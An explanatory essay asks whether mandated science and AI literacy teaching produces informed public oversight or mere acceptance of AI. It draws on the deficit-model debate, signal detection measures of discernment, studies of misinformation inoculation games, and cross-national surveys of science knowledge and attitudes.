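# Can mandated science communication produce informed public oversight of AI?

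## What are mandated science communication and informed public oversight?

Science communication is any effort to tell outsiders about a scientific field's findings and work, such as a museum exhibit, a school lesson, a television series or a leaflet about vaccines. Mandated science communication is science communication required by a law, a government plan or a funding rule. China has had a law on science popularization (*kepu*, or state-led public science education) since 2002. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that supply or use AI systems to support AI literacy among their staff, meaning the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and judge such systems. Several governments have also put AI into school curricula.

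Informed public oversight is the public's ability to examine how people build and use a technology, hold those responsible to account, and make them change course. It is easy to confuse with acceptance, which is how far people approve of a technology or are willing to use it, with or without good grounds. For example, airline passengers accept aviation even though hardly any of them could understand a maintenance record.

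Governments that order teaching about AI tend to want the public to be both alert to its risks and willing to accept it. In earlier disputes over nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified crops, scientists, sociologists and officials, many of them British, debated whether the same teaching could achieve both.

### The deficit model and its critics

Much public teaching about science assumes that people doubt a technology because they lack knowledge, and that giving them the facts will remove the doubt. Critics call this the deficit model. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), the British sociologist of science Brian Wynne dates its first explicit statements to the 1970s, when opposition to nuclear power was growing. He describes how experts began to contrast the "real" risk of a reactor with the risk the public "perceived", and lamented that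 people did not see that routine emissions endangered them less than driving a car. The comparison was fair for deaths from routine discharges, but opponents were also concerned about long-lived waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons and civil liberties.

The political scientist Jon Miller measured the deficit in the United States. In 1983 he defined scientific literacy as an understanding of basic terms and facts, how research proceeds, and policy issues that involve science. Most American adults failed to meet that standard (Simis, Madden et al., 2016, *The lure of rationality*), and the result led to calls for more science education.

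Two years later, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, the work of a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer. Critics came to treat this 1985 report as the founding statement of the deficit model, which is a little unfair. Bodmer's group wanted citizens to learn the methods and limits of science as well as its findings, so that they could weigh the claims of rival interest groups on acid rain or nuclear power. The group expected better decisions to follow, and said explicitly that wider understanding would not automatically bring agreement. But it also complained that hostility or even indifference to science and technology weakened British industry. The group wanted the public to be better at judging such claims and also more favourable to science, but it had hardly any way to tell the two apart, because nearly all the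 surveys it could find had measured attitudes and not understanding.

Wynne's best-known objection came from the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) drew on long interviews with sheep farmers there. Government scientists first told the farmers that the fallout would have no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, expecting the ban to last three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on a model of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The upland soil is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and passes through the grass into the lambs. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

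The farmers saw these errors happen, and nobody admitted to them. When researchers fenced sheep into test plots to find out whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the ground would keep caesium out of the grass, the farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition behind fences and that this would ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly dropped the trial for that reason. Many of the farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and the authorities had hidden much of the story for thirty years. Wynne concluded that people take in a scientific message together with the record of the institution behind it. One community can't show how everyone responds, and these farmers were unusual in knowing sheep and fells better than the scientists did, while few citizens know anything comparable about the AI system behind a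 chatbot.

Wynne never denied that the public is ignorant of much science, and notes that scientists are too, but rejects ignorance as the explanation for public opposition. In fieldwork that let people talk in their own terms, participants worried most about effects that nobody had predicted, and they did not usually ask for the innovation to stop. They wanted institutions to admit that surprises would come, plan for them, and allow debate about the interests and purposes behind the work.

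British policymakers seemed to concede the point in 2000. Mad cow disease had shaken confidence in the scientists who advised the government, and the House of Lords committee on science and technology, with Wynne as one of its two specialist advisers, reported a "crisis of trust". When the House of Lords (2001) debated the report, the government had accepted almost all of its 26 recommendations. Lord Jenkin of Roding, who had chaired the inquiry, said that the one-way idea of "public understanding" had to give way to dialogue, in which scientists listen as well as inform. The next speaker, Lord Winston, chairman of the parent committee, praised the report but returned to the deficit model, remarking that people's objections to science often shrink once someone explains the issues clearly.

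### Why the model survives

Wynne counts five versions, since about 1990, of the idea that the problem is something the public lacks: facts about genes, trust, the understanding that science cannot offer certainty, the understanding that "real" science has no responsibility for its applications, or knowledge of the benefits. In Wynne's account, each version lets the institutions avoid asking whether their own conduct contributed to the mistrust.

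Simis and colleagues offer more mundane reasons. Scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes, and so expect others to do the same. Few graduate programmes in the natural sciences require a course in communication, or in how people form opinions. Many scientists also picture the public as other people. When the team asked researchers at one large American university what "the public" brought to mind, three quarters of the coded answers described a group to which the respondent did not belong, and 18 per cent were openly disparaging. ("Most people are idiots", wrote one.)

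The team's statistical evidence is weaker. Researchers who thought well of the social sciences were somewhat less inclined to the deficit model, but the question concerned only nanotechnology. The result was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and attitude to the social sciences explained about 1.4 per cent of the variation between respondents.

Their argument from convenience does not depend on the survey, and it bears most directly on mandates. A government that blames ignorance has one problem with one remedy, which it can deliver through existing schools with support from parties that agree on little else. Blaming a lack of trust, religious conviction or political values is less convenient, because curriculum reform cannot change them.

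Public approval also remained an official aim after the turn to dialogue. In 2026 the Royal Society revisited Bodmer's report and endorsed two-way engagement with the public. Its reasons for funding engagement include maintaining a public mandate for science spending, building trust in science, and sustaining the public confidence that it considers essential for economic growth. An academy may reasonably want all of these, but the public could provide them without getting any better at spotting a bad project.

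### Three kinds of mandate

Laws and rules on science communication differ in whom they require to communicate. Some require the state to teach, as China's popularization law and compulsory school lessons on AI do. In these cases the sponsor, meaning the body that orders, pays for or controls the communication, is the government, which often promotes the technology too. Required teaching reaches people who would never have sought it out, but officials can show compliance by counting classes and exhibitions, regardless of what the audience learned.

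Others oblige firms or researchers to explain. Bodmer's group held that scientists should regard communicating with the public as a duty, and some research funders have since made it a condition of their grants. The AI Act's literacy article is a narrower example. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that since an amendment of July 2026 companies must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a sufficient level. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls this an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. The article covers employees and others who operate AI systems on a company's behalf, but not the people those systems affect, such as rejected loan applicants.

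A duty to consult works in the opposite direction, from the public to the authorities. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, requires member governments to let the public comment on projects such as nuclear power stations and to take due account of the comments before deciding. Consultation can be used to win public acceptance as easily as teaching can. Wynne quotes a 2004 British government plan that called for early public debate because scepticism might otherwise hold technologies back. The debates were to cover the impacts of new technologies, but not why they were being developed or for whose benefit.

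### What oversight needs

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to rank streets for repair, and the residents of one district suspect it ranks their streets too low. They first need some knowledge of the technology. If they know that such systems learn from past records, they can see how a district that rarely complained might end up at the bottom of the list.

To find out whether this happened, they need access to facts about the council's own system, not just general knowledge. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public space, proposes that cities tell residents when AI materially influences planning or management. It also proposes that cities keep documentation good enough for independent review, including a record of updates, the methods of evaluation and the rules for how officials use the results. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's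 public register of its AI systems, warns that partial or selective disclosure can look like accountability without providing any, and that it shifts the work of scrutiny onto citizens who lack the means to do it.

The residents also need discernment, the ability to tell sound claims about a technology, and sound uses of it, from unsound ones. Researchers can measure discernment separately from approval. A resident who disbelieves everything the council publishes is no more discerning than one who believes everything.

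Finally, they need a channel through which their judgment has consequences, such as an appeal, a regulator, a court, or an election. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that this channel must stay open after a system is in use, and that people must be able to raise problems collectively. On this argument, citizens of a democracy can withdraw their consent to what their government is doing now as well as choose its future course.

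The Cumbrian farmers had knowledge and discernment, at least about sheep. They lacked access to the full facts about Sellafield and had no channel that obliged the scientists to act on a warning, so their correct judgment about the fences changed nothing until the experiment had failed. Teaching would not have helped them much. In general, it can supply knowledge and perhaps discernment, but access and channels have to come from law and institutions. Not every citizen needs all four, because reviewers, journalists and courts can hold some of them on the public's behalf, provided that enough people can tell a good reviewer from a compliant one.

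### Two answers

One view is that people cannot scrutinize a technology until they have been taught about it. Somebody who does not know that a chatbot can state a falsehood fluently has no reason to ask how often it does. Bodmer's group thought an uninformed public was very vulnerable to misleading ideas, and the position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this thinking to AI, describing literacy as the "connective tissue" of governance, which turns transparency into understanding. There is also demand for teaching, since three fifths of respondents to a 2025 British survey cited by the Royal Society felt that they heard too little about science. On this view, a rise in approval after teaching is no cause for alarm, because people may have learned that some of their fears were groundless.

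The rival answer is that teaching run by a technology's promoters mainly produces approval. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, start from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's objection to schooling in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students. They examined four AI literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four teach people to operate AI, check its output and use it responsibly. None substantially covers participation in the governance of AI, although UNESCO calls students "co-creators" and Penn State pays explicit attention to labour and democracy.

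Lund and Teel attribute the gap to self-interest, arguing that the institutions that write AI curricula are typically the ones that build AI. Their sample does not support this, since it consists of a ministry, a university and international bodies. Their argument does not need that claim, though, because a labour ministry that wants workers to adopt AI has a reason to leave governance out of the lesson even if it has never built a model. A bigger limitation is that Lund and Teel read frameworks and did not test learners, so they can show what the lessons omit but not how the omission affects anyone's judgment.

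The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Lund and Teel count checking AI output and protecting one's privacy as valuable competencies, and Simis and colleagues accept that knowledge is often an important factor in attitudes, though trust frequently outweighs it. They disagree about what happens when a sponsor with a stake in adoption chooses the content. If the first answer is right, the lessons should make people better at telling sound claims about AI from unsound ones, while their approval may rise or fall. The second answer predicts manufactured acceptance, in which approval rises but the ability to judge claims does not change.

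## How can better scrutiny be told apart from greater acceptance?

After a ministry pays for a year of AI lessons, the most readily available figures are how many people attended, how much they say they learned, and how many now approve of AI. All of these can rise without the public getting any better at telling a sound AI system from an unsound one.

Attendance shows how many people a campaign reached, but where lessons are compulsory it doesn't show whether they were interested. Self-rated knowledge is slightly more relevant, but people are poor judges of it. *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration* (Guigon, Geay and Charpentier, 2026) points out that they often mistake superficial knowledge, or mere access to information, for understanding. A campaign that makes its audience feel well informed will therefore score well even if the content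 is thin. Approval may rise because people lost a groundless fear or because they watched a cheerful film about robots, and a survey that measures only support for AI won't show which.

A more useful test shows people a mixture of sound and unsound systems and counts which ones they accept.

### Measuring discernment

The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War (see Stafford's newsletter essay *Helping people spot misinformation*). An operator must decide whether a blip is an aircraft or static. One who calls every blip an aircraft never misses a real one, but raises a false alarm whenever the blip is static, so the number of aircraft spotted is not enough to judge an operator.

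In the case of AI, suppose that researchers give people descriptions of several systems, some of which passed independent tests and some of which failed, and ask which they would accept. H is the share who accept a system that passed, and F is the share who accept one that failed. Discernment is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

and the general leaning towards or against acceptance is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, below which that share of the curve lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that a person forms an impression of how sound each system is and accepts the system if that impression is above a personal threshold. Impressions of sound and unsound systems form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres is d', which is zero when people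 accept sound and unsound systems at the same rate. The position of the threshold is c, which is negative when people lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards refusing.

The figures in this table are invented. They show one public before any campaign, and the same public after either of two rival campaigns.

| | H | F | Average acceptance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
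| After campaign A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.71 |
| After campaign B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Campaign A manufactures acceptance. It raises average acceptance by 21 points, but people now accept nearly three quarters of the failed systems too, so d' is 0.84 − 0.58 = 0.26, the same as before. After campaign B, people accept slightly more of the good systems and far fewer of the bad ones, so d' rises to 0.39 − (−0.52) = 0.91. Average acceptance falls by 7.5 points, so a sponsor who looked only at acceptance would cancel campaign B and extend campaign A.

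Measured values fall within this range. In the first study of *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), participants accepted 46 per cent of true items and 28 per cent of false ones, and their average discernment was 0.52.

After campaign A, people accept most things, so H and F are both closer to 1 and have less room to differ. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 0.10 before the campaigns to 0.08. Without the z function, it would look as if campaign A had made people slightly worse judges.

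### The quarrel over misinformation games

Researchers who train people to spot false news have debated this problem. Many of their studies showed participants only false stories and counted the training a success if belief in them fell. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, objected that someone who believes nothing would get a perfect score on such a test. True news is also much more common than false news, so training that makes people doubt everything can do more harm than good. Guay and colleagues recommend showing participants both true and false items and treating discernment, or how well people tell the two apart, as the main outcome. They recommend analysing the two kinds of item separately only after that, to see which accounts for any change in discernment.

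The best-known case is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players build a fake-news empire and win followers using six tricks, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. The game is based on inoculation, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist real manipulation. Its sister game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, has the support of the British Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations, which brings it fairly close to official public teaching.

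In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned people to play the game or not. They reported that players rated false headlines as much less reliable afterwards and became more confident in their judgments. They also collected ratings of true headlines but did not report them.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed 13 experiments from five published papers on the two games. They avoided d' because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and if the widths differ, d' changes whenever the threshold does. Instead, they calculated H and F at every point of the seven-point scale on which participants had rated each headline, plotted these pairs as a curve, and measured the area under it, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for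 perfect judgment.

Compared with people who played Tetris or no game, players improved their discrimination by 0.08 of a standard deviation, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, while their general suspicion rose by 0.41. In the data from Basol and colleagues, players became more confident, but their skill did not measurably improve. The area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 for players and from 0.70 to 0.71 for the control group.

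Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest two ways this could happen. Players may demand more evidence before they trust anything, or they may have learned to recognize the six tricks and now see them everywhere, because respectable newspapers also use emotional and polarizing language. Lessons about AI could easily have the same effect. If a lesson teaches pupils that a confident tone marks a chatbot's false answers, they will start to doubt its correct answers, which have the same tone.

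The researchers behind the games responded with new experiments. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) found the same side effect in a similar game, *Harmony Square*. On the seven-point scale, players' trust in false items fell by 0.38 and their trust in real news by 0.36, so their discernment did not change. The team then ended the game with a short exercise in which players rated headlines and learned whether they had been right. With the exercise, trust in false items fell by 0.19 and trust in real news rose by 0.77. These in-game surveys compared players from different periods, so something other than the exercise may also have changed. But the team also ran two randomized laboratory experiments with *Bad News*, and players who had received feedback were still more accurate a week later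 than those who had not.

Leder and colleagues also thought their critics had exaggerated the danger, since a reader whose rating of a true headline falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still trusts it. That is reasonable for a single headline, but it does not answer Guay and colleagues' point about numbers. Readers meet far more true headlines than false ones, and a small loss of trust applies to all of the true ones. Their other proposal was to count voluntary participation as one sign that a game is "working". This makes sense for game designers, because people learn nothing from a game they don't play, but it doesn't help in judging a mandate, which can require people to take part.

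A larger reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Sander van der Linden, one of the psychologists behind the games, is a co-author. Stafford moved somewhat towards believing in inoculation after reading the paper, but noted that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. Pooling them would not correct any flaw they share, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot.

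Other evidence points the opposite way. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reports that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers did make them more discerning. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found the effects named in its title.

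The dispute is not settled. The safest reading is that the original game on its own does little or nothing for discernment, and that practice with feedback can improve it, though the size of the improvement varies a lot between studies. Both sides now test people on true and false items together. Doing the same would be a big improvement on how governments usually evaluate public teaching about technology.

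### Warranted acceptance

A defender of campaign A can reply that most AI systems are good, so persuading people to accept them benefits everyone. Acceptance is warranted when the systems have passed trustworthy tests.

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024), in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, argue that training can succeed without raising discernment, as long as it never lowers it, because the problem may be a badly placed threshold for accepting claims as true. People seem to set this threshold too high for news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. If people treat AI the same way, encouraging acceptance could correct an error.

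With the invented figures, whether this defence works depends on how many AI systems would pass independent tests. Suppose 90 out of every 100 systems on the market would pass. Before any campaign, a typical person judges 59 of the 100 correctly. Campaign A raises this to about 75 and campaign B to about 66, so campaign A does better even though it taught people nothing. If only half the systems would pass, campaign A leaves people with 54 correct judgments, one fewer than before, while campaign B gives them about 68.

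Which campaign is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If 90 of 100 systems are good, people wrongly refuse 13 or 14 fewer good systems after campaign A than after campaign B, but they accept about four more bad ones. Campaign B is therefore still the better choice if accepting a bad system does more than about three times the harm of refusing a good one. That is plausible for a system that decides who gets a hospital bed, but unlikely for a film recommender.

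Guay and colleagues allow researchers to give extra weight to belief in true news, which may be justified because true news is much more common than false news. They ask researchers to state the weights publicly before the experiment begins. A sponsor who chooses the weights afterwards can make almost any campaign look good.

Even where the defence succeeds, it relies on somebody else keeping bad systems rare. If testing became lax and the share of sound systems fell from 90 per cent to 50, the public in campaign A would still accept 72 per cent of the bad ones and would be slow to notice the change. Because that public can't tell sound systems from bad ones, it can't oversee the testers either.

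Gawronski and colleagues add a measure of myside bias, the tendency to set a lower threshold for accepting information that suits one's existing beliefs. A national campaign on AI could teach its audience to trust domestic systems and distrust foreign ones, whatever their quality, without changing average approval. Evaluators can catch this by calculating c separately for domestic and foreign systems.

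### When experts disagree about the answers

All these calculations require knowing the correct answers, which is possible for some questions about AI. An auditor can establish whether a recruitment system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and anyone can check whether a chatbot invented a reference. But specialists disagree about how likely advanced AI is to escape human control, and no test available today can show which of them is right.

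If the sponsor writes the answer key to a question like that, a high d' measures agreement with the sponsor. Official keys can be wrong even on narrower matters. British government scientists writing a quiz in the summer of 1986 would have marked down any Cumbrian farmer who correctly doubted that the sheep ban would end within three weeks. Feedback exercises of the kind Leder and colleagues recommend have the same weakness, because they also need someone to tell the learner the right answer.

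Guigon and colleagues offer a partial solution for cases where people cannot verify a claim. They suggest improving calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches the strength of the evidence. When a well-calibrated person rates each of a set of claims 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent of them come true. Calibration training has improved forecasters' performance in geopolitical tournaments, but Guigon and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the skill carries over to judging contested information or how long it lasts. Evaluators could measure calibration on AI questions by asking people for predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether a regulator will withdraw a particular type of system.

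For questions that will stay open longer, evaluators can at least check whether learners know that specialists disagree and can give the main reasons on each side. If nearly all the students in a class finish their lessons agreeing on a question that divides specialists, they have probably learned a conclusion without understanding the subject.

### Designs that can show cause

Even a good measure cannot show by itself that a campaign changed people's judgment. Judgment also changes because of the news, because people have grown used to the test, or because the second test was easier than the first. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that in one trial of *Go Viral!*, people who had only played Tetris were better at telling true news from false a week later. The headlines in the later test were probably easier.

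Randomized trials deal with this by letting chance decide who gets the teaching. A government could draw lots to decide which schools begin AI lessons this year and which next year, and test both groups in the meantime. The test's design matters nearly as much as the random assignment. An Indian study of the game *Bad News* with 1,002 participants found a substantial gain in the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order, and the gain disappeared. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit. They recommend using many more headlines than the two true and six false ones in each test, and adding a control group that sees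 the same material without the training.

Very large samples create the opposite problem by making trivial effects statistically significant. Seabrooke and colleagues cite a Swedish classroom study in which 516 pupils discriminated significantly better after the game, but by only 0.06 of a standard deviation. A mandate that reaches millions will nearly always show a statistically significant effect, so its evaluators should say in advance how big an improvement would justify the cost.

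It also matters who evaluates a programme. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about a widely cited meta-analysis that favoured inoculation. The American Psychological Association had already drawn on that analysis in a consensus statement. Before relying on such evidence, officials would do well to wait until people with no stake in the programme have reproduced it.

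Delayed follow-up shows whether the learning lasts. The extra suspicion that *Bad News* produced had disappeared after nine weeks, except among players whom researchers had kept retesting. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (2023) describes a randomized trial of a five-day game in which players got better at recognizing misinformation, but the improvement did not persist at follow-up. Because repeated testing can itself prolong an effect, evaluators should test a different group at each of one week, three months and a year.

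The follow-up should also resemble the situation in which people will need the skill. According to *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), there is good evidence that trained people recognize manipulation techniques when a researcher asks them to, but much less evidence that they notice them unprompted while scrolling. Similarly, a pupil who can identify a biased AI system in an exam may not think to question one that has turned down a parent's loan application.

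Lotteries are impossible once a law applies to everyone, and the best substitute is then a natural experiment, in which an administrative accident sorts people into groups. For example, one province may introduce AI lessons two years before its neighbour, or a rule may apply only to children born after a certain date. Researchers can compare how discernment changes in the two groups, assuming that both would otherwise have changed alike. That assumption fails if the first province volunteered because its people were already keen on AI. It is safer with birth dates, since a child born on 31 August differs very little from one born on 1 September. The province comparison also requires measurements of H and F from before the lessons began, which a government that collected only attendance and approval figures cannot obtain later.

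## Do people who know more science judge new technologies differently?

The deficit model predicts that well-informed people approve of new technologies more than badly informed people do. Survey researchers can test this by giving people a short science quiz and asking their opinions of new technologies. People with higher scores are generally more favorable, but only slightly, and for some technologies the link disappears.

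### What 193 surveys found

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, combined 193 surveys of national random samples, carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They analysed the original answers rather than published results, partly because journals are more likely to publish a striking correlation than the lack of one. The surveys measured knowledge with true-or-false statements, such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and opinions on science in general, nuclear power, genetic medicine, genetically modified food and environmental science.

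For each survey, the team estimated how strongly quiz scores were associated with favourable attitudes among people of the same sex, age and level of education. The 499 estimates averaged 0.08, which means that someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the quiz is, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. If attitudes follow a bell curve, and two people of the same age, sex and schooling are one standard deviation apart on the quiz, the higher scorer will be the more favourable about 52 times in 100.

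Allum and colleagues call the link "shallow but broad". It is small, but unlikely to be explained by which surveys they happened to find. When they added 200 hypothetical estimates of exactly zero, the average fell only to 0.05 and remained statistically significant.

The link between knowledge and attitudes also varies with the subject. For general scientific knowledge, the link was 0.14 with attitudes to science as a whole, and not significantly different for nuclear power or genetic medicine. It was practically zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge closer to the subject mattered more. When the quiz asked about genes and biology, the link with attitudes to modified food was about 0.07, based on the team's coefficients.

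The negative figure for environmental science may partly reflect how the survey measured attitudes, rather than hostility. Agreeing that science would solve environmental problems while people went on living much as before counted as a favourable attitude, but a well-informed person has good reason to doubt that claim. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who did well on the biology quizzes were more favourable to environmental science, a result the team found strange.

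All these surveys measured whether people accept a technology, not how well they judge it. They can test the deficit model's prediction that knowledge increases approval, but they cannot show whether knowledge makes people better overseers.

Earlier researchers had suggested that the link would weaken in rich countries, where people take science for granted and grow more suspicious of it. Allum and colleagues found that national income made no difference, and that differences between countries explained only about a tenth of the variation in their estimates. But most of the 40 countries were European, and China was not among them.

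### Britain in 2025

Ipsos surveyed 5,281 people aged 16 or over for *Public Attitudes to Science* between February and July 2025, on behalf of Britain's national research funder. The share who felt informed about science had fallen from 51 per cent in 2019 to 43 per cent. Yet only 13 per cent thought that the harm from science outweighed its benefits, the lowest figure on record, compared with 32 per cent in 1988. Some of the change since 2019 may come from the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires.

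According to Katherine Mathieson of the Royal Institution, in *What do the UK public really think about science?*, people who feel informed about a technology usually feel positive about it too. Artificial intelligence was an exception. Many people felt relatively well informed about it, but 33 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36 per cent thought the reverse. People aged 16 to 24 were another exception, as they felt better informed than older people but were less likely to agree that scientists make a valuable contribution to society.

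The survey gave respondents no information, so its figures on AI can't establish Ipsos's conclusion that information alone does not build trust, though that conclusion may be true.

Its finding about "science capital" is more useful for judging oversight. Ipsos used this term for how much contact people have had with science and scientists through family, work, study, leisure or the media. People with more of it trusted scientists more, but were also more sceptical about how science influences government. If knowledge or contact simply made people more approving, they should have been more approving of both. They seem to have distinguished between researchers and the officials who use their work, although the survey cannot show whether their scepticism was deserved.

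### Knowledge of science and knowledge of politics

Wynne and other critics argued that people judge a technology partly by the institutions behind it. For a long time, their evidence came mainly from interviews and case studies such as the Cumbrian one, while defenders of the deficit model relied on surveys. In *Science in society*, Sturgis and Allum (2004) tested both ideas on the same 1996 British survey. They found that the link between people's science quiz scores and their attitudes to science depended on how much they knew about politics.

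Sturgis and Allum concluded that knowledge clearly matters, though in a more complicated way than the deficit model allows. If they are right, the same physics lesson may have different effects on someone who knows how a nuclear regulator works and someone who has never heard of the regulator. Most quizzes and many lessons cover only the physics, even though a citizen who wants to challenge a decision needs to know who made it and where to complain.

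### Which causes which

None of these surveys can show that knowledge produces approval. People who already like science may watch more documentaries and so score higher on the quiz. A third factor could also cause both. A child with an inspiring chemistry teacher, or a mother who works in a laboratory, may grow up knowing more science and liking it more, even if the knowledge itself doesn't increase the liking.

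Adjusting for age, sex and education rules out some of these explanations, but two people with the same degree can still differ in upbringing, curiosity and trust in institutions. Allum and colleagues avoided causal claims for this reason.

The problem gets worse when researchers use surveys to predict what teaching would do. *Attitudes to biotechnology* estimated what public opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed people do now. It found that the effect of knowledge depended on the application of biotechnology and on a person's social position, and so rejected a simple deficit model. But the estimate predicts the results of teaching only if people who are taught the facts come to think like similar people who already know them. Many of those who already know them chose to learn about the subject, and people who would never have chosen it may respond differently to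 compulsory lessons.

A correlation of zero does not prove that knowledge has no influence. If knowledge made half the public more favourable to a technology and the other half less favourable, the two effects could cancel out. Research on climate change suggests that something like this can happen.

### Better informed and further apart

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their scientific knowledge and ability to reason with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numerical reasoning. If public doubt about climate change came from ignorance, they should have been more worried.

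The average combined two opposite trends. The team had sorted people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect established rank and dislike collective interference with business, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective provision. On average, the first group rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 and the second at 7.4. As the combined test score rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups disagreed most among the best informed. Their disagreement over the risks of nuclear power also grew with knowledge.

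Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain more from agreeing with their friends than from being right about the climate. Colleagues may shun an Oklahoma City oil refinery worker who worries about global warming, while the worker's opinion has no effect on global temperatures. In their account, knowledge helps people find evidence for their group's position and explain away the rest. They presented this as a provisional interpretation that needed experiments to confirm it.

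The word "impact" in their title is too strong for a single survey, and the two trends are no stronger than the weak links that Allum and colleagues found. The two groups, which differed in their values, were more than four points apart on the scale, and knowledge merely widened that gap. Still, the result is a problem for the deficit model. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, so in one group the people who knew more made judgments further from the evidence.

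*Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) tested for the same pattern on six subjects in a large national survey of Americans. It compared people by general education, science courses taken, and scores on a science quiz. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, the gap between liberals and conservatives widened with at least two of the three measures. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, it did not widen with any of them.

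This suggests that polarization depends on whether a subject has become tied to political or religious identity, and the other two had not at the time of the 2006 and 2010 interviews. Drummond and Fischhoff speculate that educated people learn more quickly which side their group has taken. If so, governments would do better to teach about a technology before the parties divide over it.

Another, simpler explanation could be that education raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge. Confidence seems to be part of the problem, since the strongest opponents of a scientific consensus tend to overrate what they know, according to PsyPost's *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (2022).

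Some of the evidence is thin. The analysis of climate change used only 141 respondents. The survey's questions about evolution and the Big Bang did not separate what people believed from what they thought scientists believed, so a religious respondent could know the theory and still give an answer scored as wrong. Drummond and Fischhoff leave open whether education causes the polarization. They also found that people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings on all six subjects, but trust did not measurably narrow the political gaps.

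Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023), in *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, argue that researchers had generalized from a few unusual topics. They asked two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, how much they agreed with a statement about each of 17 subjects that Americans believe to be politically divisive. The parties disagreed surprisingly little on most of them. Basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of scientifically accurate beliefs, and people who reasoned better generally held more accurate beliefs whatever their politics.

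Of the 1,018 people in the second sample, 453 failed at least one attention check. The team had planned to exclude them but kept them in, though it reports similar correlations for those who passed.

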